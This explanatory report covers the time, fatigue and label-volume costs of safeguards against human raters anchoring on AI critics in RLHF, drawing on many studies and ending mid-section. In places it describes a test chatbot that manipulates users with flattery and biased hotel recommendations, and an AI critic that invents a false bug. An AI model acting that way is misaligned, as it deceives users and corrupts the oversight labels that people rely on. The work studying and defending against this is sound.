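# What it costs to keep human raters from anchoring on AI critiques: time, fatigue and label volume

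## What do the safeguards ask of a rater, and what counts as a cost?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models using people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers pay raters to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, then train the model to give the kinds of answers raters prefer. A rater may also see a critique of the answers written by another AI model, called the critic. A good critique helps the rater notice errors, but a wrong one can pull the rater toward a wrong verdict. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which a person's judgment shifts toward the first opinion they see.

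Developers can guard against anchoring by adding a step to the task. They can have raters judge before the critique appears, direct them to the evidence, or show them a second critique arguing the other side. Each step takes paid time and attention that could have gone into more judgments, so a developer needs to know how much it takes and whether the labels improve enough to justify it.

### One comparison

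McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) give an example of the task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. ChatGPT was prompted to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. Its answer checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir", which is insecure because the path to a neighboring folder named /safedir2 starts with the same text. OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, flagged the flaw and recommended commonpath, a function that compares whole folder names.

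Suppose a rater is shown that answer as A, next to an answer B that converts the path to its full form and then applies commonpath. The rater reads the prompt, the two answers and the critique, then labels the pair by clicking on B.

The developer then uses the label to train a reward model, which scores each answer to predict which one raters would prefer. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B to A is 1 / (1 + exp(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for B means about 73%. Each label for B slightly raises B's score and lowers A's. The developer next trains the AI model to write answers that score well, so a wrong label pushes it toward worse answers.

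According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes grow subtler as the model improves, and raters find them harder to spot. The company was therefore starting to bring AI critics into its labeling work. McAleese and colleagues asked experienced contractors to review code without a critic, and let them run the code and consult manuals. The contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique and still caught far fewer planted bugs than the AI critics did.

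Critiques also change ratings. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases they said that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques marked down only 6%. Part of that gap comes from selection, since the people who saw critiques reviewed only answers that the critic had flagged. The rest could come from critiques helping people find real errors or persuading them to lower ratings without good reason, and it's impossible to tell from the two percentages how much each contributed.

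### When the critique is wrong

The critic might instead report that B crashes whenever the user supplies a relative path. The comment sounds expert because commonpath does fail on a mix of full and relative paths, and a rater who trusts the comment picks A. But the crash can't happen, because B converts the path one line earlier.

That is over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. The opposite, under-reliance, would occur if the rater were so wary of the critic that they disregarded its true comment about A. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel after seeing problems that a critic invented.

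Studies of similar tasks give some idea of how strongly people anchor on AI advice. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts assessed cases unaided and again with an AI recommendation. With their first assessment held fixed, a recommendation one unit higher was associated with a final estimate about half a unit higher, and the pull was stronger under time pressure. Some of this is sensible, since good advice deserves weight, but the harm shows up in cases the AI gets wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had raters check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. On sentences the AI had misjudged, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than raters who had no help.

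A critique might anchor raters by drawing their attention to one dimension of an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes raters as building a judgment on whichever dimension is salient when answers have both strengths and weaknesses. A critique that dwells on crashes makes crashes salient, and raters may then overlook security.

Adding raters may not fix anchoring if they all read the same AI critique. In a feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who scored a research paper from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores prove very little, and either set could be closer to the truth, but if a shared critique is wrong, a majority vote can repeat its mistake.

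A developer also can't count on catching bad labels later. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators didn't notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences, and reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard metrics.

### The same comparison with a safeguard

A cognitive-forcing step makes the rater think before accepting advice. In the version Jain and colleagues mention, the rater makes an initial decision before the advice appears. On the Python task, the rater reads the prompt and both answers and records a choice of B before the critique opens. The rater then reads the false crash report, weighs it against the reasons for choosing B, and submits a final verdict that keeps or changes the choice. The step adds a first verdict, a reconsideration and a second verdict. These additions look small, but the first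 reading may also slow down, because the rater has to find flaws without the critique's help.

Another cognitive-forcing step is an enforced wait. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study in which experts compared paintings, required at least ten seconds per pair before submission. The study involved no critic, but the mechanism is the same. A wait adds time only when it is longer than the rater would have spent anyway. The experts' median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair, so the ten-second minimum did not delay them on a typical pair.

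In an evidence check, the rater consults sources or quotations before deciding. For the crash report, the rater opens the manual entry for commonpath, finds out when the function fails, and checks whether that can happen in answer B. A careful rater might also run both functions on a path into /safedir2. On factual questions the work is mostly reading. In one display tested by Jain and colleagues, raters saw search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. Raters were warned that the quotations might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant, and had to judge this for themselves.

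Raters can see evidence alongside a critique or instead of it. Replacing the critique with evidence removes some reading and adds some, so a list of actions isn't enough to work out the net time.

Competing critiques give the rater two opposed cases. One critique favors A and contains the false crash report. The other favors B and points to the line that converts the path and to the gap in A's check. The rater reads the extra critique, finds where the two conflict, goes back to the code to settle it, and chooses. Jain and colleagues built a display of this kind for fact-checking, with one full AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. It gave raters twice as much text as the next longest form of help. The researchers suspect that the length led some raters to disengage, in which case the display would have taken up screen space but added little reading.

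### Seven costs

"Cost" covers several quantities, and a study that measures one of them may be silent on the others.

| Cost | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Added minutes per item | Extra working time on one comparison | Timestamps in the rating interface |
| Throughput | Usable labels per rater-hour | Labels divided by hours |
| Mental demand | How hard the rater has to think | Rater's own report |
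| Satisfaction | How well the rater likes the task | Rater's own report |
| Fatigue | Decline in energy or care over a session | Trends in pace and errors; surveys |
| Dropout | Share of raters who quit early or don't return | Participation records |
| Labels lost | Labels that a fixed budget no longer buys | Calculation from throughput and pay |

To measure the cost of any of the seven safeguards, a researcher should compare rating with a critique and the safeguard to rating with the critique alone. A baseline with no critique would mix the cost of the safeguard with the cost of having a critic.

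Throughput is the easiest measure to misread. In their first experiment, Jain and colleagues got 25.2 ratings per rater-hour from people working unaided on the full set of sentences, and later they got 14.2. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of assistance, because the later figure comes from harder sentences and averages ten conditions, one of them unaided. The paid hour also included a tutorial for newcomers, so dividing 60 minutes by the number of ratings overstates the time spent on each sentence.

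An extra step adds less time when it overlaps with work the rater already has to do. Two studies illustrate this, though neither tested a safeguard against a critic. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to choose between two long answers, mark passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons for each mark. This took 455 seconds a pair, 9% more than the 419 seconds for the choice alone, probably because close reading of the query and both answers already filled most of the time. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected reasons in a separate stage after annotators had made their choices. The annotators reviewed replays of their own sessions and explained their thinking aloud, all of which was additional work.

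Raters' goodwill doesn't necessarily depend on how long a task takes. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories, at an overall median of 5.2 minutes a pair, and received $100. All seven rated the experience 4 or 5 out of 5. Four reported no fatigue, and the pace stayed stable. The researchers had picked these seven from 70 applicants, partly for their interest in the work, so ordinary contract raters might be less patient. Raters could also resent a short delay, such as a ten-second lock on every item, that would barely show in the time records.

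Effort and fatigue also matter because they can change the labels. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency among annotators to under-report errors in AI-made labels, which saved them the work of correcting those errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort preference labels, and that the distortion carries over into the reward model. Three of the seven story readers reported fatigue. One thought it would have changed the answers, and the other two said "maybe", though their timings showed nothing unusual.

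When raters drop out, fewer rating hours are available, and timing each item doesn't measure that loss. Dropout needs its own records, because hours can fall short for other reasons. Jain and colleagues sought 256 rating hours for each condition in their second round but received 185 on average, which they attributed to the small number of active raters in each group.

### From minutes to labels

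A rater who spends *t* minutes on an item produces 60/*t* labels an hour. If a safeguard adds *a* minutes to each item, the share of labels lost is *a*/(*t* + *a*).

If a comparison takes 2.5 minutes without safeguards and 4 minutes with them (illustrative figures), the time per label rises by 60% and output falls by 37.5%, from 24 labels an hour to 15. The two percentages describe the same change and are easy to confuse. With 1,000 rater-hours, a developer would collect 15,000 labels instead of 24,000. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each label would cost $2 instead of $1.25.

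Adding the same 90 seconds to a one-minute judgment would reduce the number of labels a rater produces in a given time by 60%, while adding them to the 419-second comparisons of CH-Wang and colleagues would reduce it by about 18%. A result in seconds is therefore hard to apply to another task unless the starting time is also reported.

The calculation assumes that raters work at a steady pace and none drop out, and it counts careful and careless labels equally. Whether 15 labels made with the safeguard are worth more than 24 quick ones depends on the errors the safeguard prevents.

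Added rating time costs more when the raters are experts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work, partly by choosing between two documents and partly by scoring single documents against a rubric, a list of set criteria. A choice took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score took 4.73. Rubric scoring was also worse at recovering the quality differences that the researchers had built in, though some of the advantage of choosing may reflect a preference for longer documents. The 3,069 judgments took about 242 hours, which Yang and colleagues value at $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. This figure is imputed, since some of the lawyers worked pro bono. At the same average of about $200 an hour, another minute and a half per judgment would add about $15,000.

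## How much time and goodwill do cognitive-forcing steps cost?

In the best-known experiment on cognitive-forcing steps, people followed wrong AI advice less often and liked the system nearly as much as ordinary AI advice. The researchers didn't publish separate times for the steps, so the time they add mostly has to be calculated.

### Three steps tested on pictures of meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, and then picked a replacement with a similar flavor from about ten more. The researchers analyzed the answers of 199 people, after dropping 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who saw only designs that the paper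 leaves out.

A simulated AI identified the key ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. In the rest it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one, which was in fact low in carbohydrates. There were six conditions. In one, people worked without the AI. Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The other three designs each had a forcing step:

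- *AI on demand.* The suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- *Answer first.* The participant chose without help, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- *Wait.* A "processing" message stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in each block was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve.

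| Outcome | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI on the ingredient, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1–5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
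| Found the task difficult (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps cut over-reliance on the key ingredient from 64% to 48%, and correct choices rose from 8% to 27%. People without the AI got 49% right on the same meals, so the steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Over-reliance on the whole answer, which included the replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

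Accuracy across all meals barely changed, which suggests that the steps did some harm on meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that people picked the right ingredient on roughly 72% of those meals with an ordinary design and roughly 67% with a forcing step. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues also interpreted the experiment as showing that the steps reduced reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). On these rough figures, a forcing step would lower average accuracy if the AI were wrong on fewer than about one item in five.

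If the critic is fairly reliable, forcing steps are therefore unlikely to raise the average accuracy of single labels by much. They could still be useful if raters make independent mistakes instead of copying the same ones from a shared critique, because a majority vote can cancel independent mistakes.

The experiment also doesn't show which of the three steps a developer should choose. About 44 people used each design, and the differences among the three were not statistically significant. The choice affects how much time raters spend, because waiting takes thirty seconds and clicking a button takes one.

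A randomized experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, provides better evidence for answering first. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it, either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Those who chose first were less likely to repeat a misleading recommendation, and the advantage came mostly from the trials where the AI was wrong. Trainees who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than a group with no AI, although that group followed a somewhat different procedure.

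### What the steps cost in minutes

Buçinca and colleagues report only one time, an average of 15 minutes for the whole study. That averages at most 35 seconds for each of the 26 meals, since the total includes the instructions and questionnaires. A 30-second wait was therefore long for this task, and 13 such waits would take six and a half minutes.

If raters do nothing useful during a 30-second wait, adding it to a 2.5-minute comparison cuts output from 24 labels an hour to 20, and the developer pays for ten minutes of waiting in every hour. The same wait would cut output from 144 pairs an hour to about 65 for the painting experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, who took about 25 seconds a pair. For the long answers that CH-Wang and colleagues used, output would fall only from 8.6 to 8.0 an hour.

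These losses are upper limits, because a rater can read while waiting. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own answer during the delay and then check the AI's explanation against it. In a comparison task, the rater could use the 30 seconds to read the prompt and the two answers, so the delay might add no time and still prevent the rater from starting with the critique. But it is probably a weak safeguard on long items, because a rater who wants to copy the critic's verdict on a seven-minute comparison can wait out the 30 seconds without reading the answers and then copy it.

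Having raters answer before they see the critique adds a less predictable amount of time. Let *u* be the time a rater needs to reach a verdict alone, *r* the time to read the critique and reconsider, and *t* the time the whole task takes with the critique visible from the start. Answering first adds *u* + *r* − *t*.

Suppose a first verdict takes two minutes and the review takes one. A careful rater who would have spent 2.5 minutes with the critique in view spends only half a minute more. A rater who would have skimmed the answers and accepted the critic's verdict within a minute now spends three, so the step adds two minutes. These times are all illustrative. The step adds the most time for raters who lean most heavily on the critic, who also need the step most. Some of the apparent loss of throughput is therefore time that raters should already have been spending. Vasconcelos and colleagues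 suggest viewing forcing steps similarly, as interventions that change how much effort a decision takes.

Showing the critique only on request might even save time, since raters can skip it. The risk is under-reliance, because a critique they skip may be right.

To replace this arithmetic with measurements, researchers need to record decision time and accuracy in the same experiment. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) covers both. Its motivating example is an emergency-room doctor who needs AI help to make faster and more accurate decisions. A labeling firm wants the same two things from a critic, so it would be hard to persuade the firm to adopt a forcing step that improves accuracy but uses up all the time the critic saves.

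### Did people dislike the steps?

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated the designs with forcing steps as significantly more complex than those without, with an average of 2.95 rather than 2.64 on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less keen to use the designs with forcing steps and trusted them slightly less, but neither difference was significant. They found the task no harder. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, but the average ratings support only a weaker claim.

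The loss of goodwill also looks small when both kinds of AI help are compared with no AI, because people still preferred the more awkward system to working alone. On the question about frequent use, ordinary AI help raised the average rating by 0.65 points over no help, and AI help with a forcing step raised it by 0.49.

The claimed trade-off rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse, and people who found the task more difficult tended to pick the right ingredient more often. Either the designs or differences between people could have produced this pattern. Someone who tends to trust AI may rate it highly and follow its mistakes whichever design they use. Someone who checks every suggestion will find the task harder and catch more errors. Since the individual designs within each group didn't differ significantly on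 any rating, the experiment gives little reason to think that a step has to be unpopular to work.

The study also gives little reason to think that raters would tolerate the steps all day. Participants rated each design after a single block of 13 meals, which is too short for fatigue or habituation to show. They also received a flat $2.50 for the study, so a slower design lowered their hourly earnings only once and by a small amount. A rater paid by the label would lose earnings on every item.

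### Prompts that make people question an AI's plan

A forcing step can also be a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions on 214 people reviewing AI-written work. In each of five writing tasks, participants read the AI's step-by-step plan and the draft based on it, then rated whether the work was ready to use. They then completed the forcing step, rated the work again, and wrote feedback. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. The researchers counted participants as over-relying when they accepted one of these flawed drafts in their feedback.

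One group had to pick a step of the plan and identify an assumption behind it. A second had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference was significant. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues' main comparisons therefore don't establish that the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt, although they call it the most effective at reducing over-reliance.

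A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reports accuracy of 33% in the assumptions group and 52% in the group with no prompt. These figures are probably error rates, which would favor the assumptions prompt. In the same analysis, people do better on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw results show them doing worse, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. Even if the figures are error rates, the evidence is mixed, because one test of the difference from no prompt is significant (p = 0.002) and another, corrected for multiple comparisons, is not (p = 0.33).

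The results on effort are more encouraging, since reported cognitive load did not differ significantly among the four groups. Participants also found the assumptions prompt alone less demanding than the two prompts together.

The prompts may have taken substantial time even though reported effort was low, and the results include no completion times by group. Participants had to examine the assumptions behind only one step of the plan, but on average they examined more than one. In separate interviews with 12 people, the prompts led participants to inspect parts of the plan they had skipped and to go back to the source material. A safeguard should encourage this extra checking, but it takes time.

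People's opinions of the prompts were a poor guide to how well they worked. Participants who completed both prompts rated them more helpful than did those who completed only one, yet their over-reliance was not significantly lower than any other group's. Ghosh and colleagues say that users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the two prompts' ratings did not differ significantly. In the interviews, six of the 12 people preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt. One of the other two preferred no prompt, to concentrate on the task "without extra steps".

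### When more effort does not help

More demanding steps aren't always more effective. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or promoting one hotel over a better one. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. People who could dismiss the warning followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who got no warnings. People who had to write a reply before continuing followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure.

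With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from the written reply. On average, the program interrupted each person in the written-reply group about 13 times in 28 turns, and about four of those interruptions came at points where the researchers had scripted no manipulation. When a warning is dismissible, people can clear a mistaken one with a click, but a compulsory reply takes the same effort whether or not anything is wrong. A developer who makes raters respond to every critique would have the same problem if most critiques were sound.

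Another approach is to hold back part of the AI's reasoning so that people have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers with a partial explanation than with none, but the complete solution worked better still.

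That result fits poorly with the idea that people need to struggle to notice mistakes. A complete path through a network is easy to check, so showing all of it may help people more than making them reconstruct it. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly found, across five studies with 731 people, that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. A critique that identifies the exact line of faulty code might therefore be safer for raters than a vague one, even without a forcing step.

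Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps on 373 people who were judging the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies using biased AI recommendations. None of the three steps reduced the bias in people's decisions.

An earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, shows how such bias can enter. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. For each participant, the researchers randomly assigned the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased AI recommendations skewed participants' decisions, but decisions stayed unbiased when the AI only flagged a risk without recommending an action.

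The contrast with the meal experiment may arise because some AI errors are visible in a single case and others aren't. A participant who looked carefully at the meal picture could spot the ingredient that the AI had missed. A biased recommendation to call the police can look reasonable in each case, because the bias shows only across many cases. Raters could face the same difficulty with a critic that consistently favors, say, longer answers, since thinking harder about one comparison wouldn't necessarily expose the bias. Having the critic describe a possible problem without giving a verdict would add no step to the task, though the hotline experiment is only indirect evidence that this would work for critiques.

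The table sets out the costs and effects for the steps with comparable results.

| Step | Added time | Effect on over-reliance | Satisfaction or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand, answer first or wait (Buçinca and colleagues) | Not reported; the wait lasts up to 30 seconds by design | 64% to 48% on the key choice | Preference and difficulty: no significant change; complexity: higher |
| Assumptions prompt (Ghosh and colleagues) | Not reported | Lower than with the what-if prompt; not significantly different from no prompt | Load: no significant change |
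| What-if prompt (Ghosh and colleagues) | Not reported | Not significantly different from no prompt | Load: no significant change |
| Both prompts (Ghosh and colleagues) | Not reported | Not significantly different from no prompt | Load: no significant change; rated most helpful |
| Dismissible warning (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Not reported | 71.7% to 53.7% | Not measured |
| Warning with compulsory reply (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Not reported | 71.7% to 63.0%, not significant | Not measured |

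### Who benefits?

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, earlier research in several fields consistently found that people high in the trait look for more information and process it more deeply. They might therefore make better use of a step that gives them time to think.

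Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition with four questions and split participants at the median. On meals where the AI was wrong, the forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in the trait, the share went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The researchers conclude that forcing steps mostly help people who already like to think hard, and warn that the steps could widen the gap between the two groups.

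The gap is less clear for the key ingredient alone. There, correct choices rose significantly in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group, but only the high group's drop was significant. People low in the trait started with less over-reliance partly because they made more mistakes of their own. A significant drop in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups responded differently, so the evidence for unequal benefits is suggestive at best.

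The loss of goodwill, however, appeared only among people high in need for cognition. When the system included a forcing step, they gave lower ratings for wanting to use it often (3.44, down from 3.75) and for trusting it (3.56, down from 3.89). They also found it more complex. Ratings from people low in need for cognition did not change significantly, and their average preference for the system was slightly higher with a forcing step. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking felt they didn't need to be made to do it, but the experiment didn't test their reasons.

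Later studies don't settle who benefits. In the psychiatric experiment, the steps were especially ineffective among people low in need for cognition, which fits what Buçinca and colleagues concluded. Ghosh and colleagues found no clear relationship between need for cognition and how accurately people judged the AI's work. They also found that people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were less likely to change their first rating of a draft, which seems to conflict with the idea that thoughtful people respond most to a prompt. A labeling firm has little basis so far for using personality tests to decide which raters should get a forcing step.

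## How much longer do evidence checks take, and what do they buy?

Unlike a forcing step, an evidence check can remove the critic's verdict from the task. In the two studies that compared how long raters took with evidence and with an AI's explanation, evidence added between 8 seconds and a minute and a half per item. Raters with evidence caught many more of the AI's mistakes but made more errors when the AI was right, so the effect on average accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong.

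### Ten versions of one fact-checking task

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, in the fact-checking study described earlier. The raters came from Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and the sentences they rated came from Google's Gemini. All raters could search the web, including those without AI help.

An AI fact-checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence.

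The main results cover 280 sentences where that confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, so a rater who always copied its verdict would have done worse than the average rater working alone.

In a sample output about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, one quotation gives the adult requirement as 40 mg a day, and another gives the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. Raters who see only the quotations have to compare the two numbers themselves, while the full output includes the comparison, followed by the verdict "Accurate".

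Each of the ten versions had its own group of about 72 raters. One group had no AI help. One saw search results, and another saw search results plus the selected quotations. Six saw combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

| What raters saw | Correct, all 280 sentences | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong |
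|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Only raters who saw quotations without a verdict did significantly better than raters working alone. About five of the six points of improvement came from sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, raters with quotations did about as well as raters without help. So the quotations did little to help raters catch the AI's errors, but they also didn't make raters more likely to repeat them.

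The full output, by contrast, produced the best results when the AI was right and by far the worst when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score did not remove this over-reliance. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone did not cause significant over-reliance, though accuracy fell somewhat.

The evidence that quotations work better is weaker than the table suggests. The improvement over no help has a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine such comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple tests would make it non-significant. Quotations did significantly better than the two opposed outputs and a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the full output.

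Raters who saw two opposing outputs did about as well as unaided raters, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they avoided over-reliance but gained nothing from the AI's correct work. Jain and colleagues note that they had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, so a version trained to do so might have been more useful.

### How much slower were the raters?

All nine kinds of help slowed raters down. Raters took longest when they saw only search results, perhaps because these contained the most text. Quotations took much longer than no help and longer than some of the other displays. Showing a confidence score also tended to add time. Jain and colleagues describe these differences in words and a chart but don't give the minutes for each display.

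Search results alone took the most time and brought no significant gain, so a developer who wants raters to check evidence should probably select the relevant quotations for them. Ready-made evidence didn't save time overall. Raters without help had to find their own sources but finished sooner, possibly because many of them searched very little.

Hourly output fell between the study's first and second waves, as described earlier, but the sentences also became harder, so the drop doesn't show how much time the evidence checks added. A follow-up experiment gives a better estimate, but only of the total time per sentence, because it had no unaided group for comparison. Its raters, who had search results and quotations, judged the second wave's sentences at 14.8 an hour, or about four minutes each, including the time newcomers spent on a tutorial.

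In a third wave, raters worked from the full set of sentences again and completed only 13.0 ratings an hour, about half the first wave's rate, so harder sentences can't explain the whole drop. But this figure combines four groups, three with AI help and one without. The raters were also more experienced by then and may have worked more carefully.

The study also tested whether raters would use evidence better if given a reason to take more care. Raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. The bonus slowed raters by about the same amount in every version tested but did not raise overall accuracy. Unaided raters scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, while raters with quotations scored 72.4% with it and 73.3% without it. Neither difference was significant.

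The extra care did help in one case, as unaided raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences that the AI had misjudged, though the gain was barely significant. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on the AI even with the bonus. On this evidence, a developer would do better to remove the verdict than to pay for such a bonus and the slower work.

### Practiced raters gained nothing

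The benefit of quotations disappeared as raters gained experience. By the third wave, many had practiced on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Without help, raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. The less experienced raters had been about as accurate with quotations. Adding quotations now made no significant difference, and showing the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

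The quotations may at first have made up for skills that raters later learned, such as finding a reliable source and noticing which part of a sentence needs checking. The waves also differed in who took part, so practice may not be the only cause. Either way, a developer with long-serving raters can't assume that an evidence display tested on newcomers will be worth the time it takes. On difficult sentences, these raters were as accurate without AI help as with the evidence check, and probably faster.

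### Minutes per claim

An earlier experiment does report how many minutes people took. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them misleading. One group of judges saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and another saw a ChatGPT explanation that included a verdict.

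People spent 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation. At those rates, a rater could judge about 24 claims an hour with paragraphs or 59 with explanations. Overall accuracy was 73% with paragraphs and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim.

The averages combine two opposite results. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims, and on those, people with the explanation were right 87% of the time, against 79% for people with the paragraphs. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with the explanation were right only 35% of the time, worse than guessing, against 54% for people with the paragraphs.

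Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *To Believe or Not To Believe* that evidence checks added much less time. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the details with plausible false ones. Participants checked the details against the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation from a second AI.

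Correct judgments took an average of 45.8 seconds with the full article, 33.0 with the paragraphs and 25.4 with the explanation. Using paragraphs instead of explanations would therefore reduce output by 23%, and using full articles by 45%. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, using paragraphs reduced output by 60%.

The amount of text probably explains much of the gap between the studies. Si and colleagues showed ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, about 1,900 words, which few people could read in two and a half minutes, so participants must have skimmed. Each claim also required at least two sentences of evidence. In nearly a fifth of cases the paragraphs lacked some of that evidence, and participants were much less accurate on those claims. A developer can save time by showing less text, but raters then depend more on the search finding the right passage.

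In the study by Irons and colleagues, overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, at 86% with the full article, 83% with paragraphs and 81% with explanations. But the groups again made different mistakes. People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the AI's answers, though only about 70% were correct. The accuracy and acceptance figures imply that they caught about 40% of the false answers, compared with about 81% for people with paragraphs and 74% for those with the full article.

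Participants found paragraphs hardly more work than explanations, rating their workload at 9.7 with paragraphs, 9.5 with explanations and 11.6 with the full article on a scale from 0 to 20. Paragraphs were also as easy to use as explanations. But for lists and summaries, which draw on more of the article, people with paragraphs rejected too many correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain everything they needed.

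### When does evidence beat an explanation?

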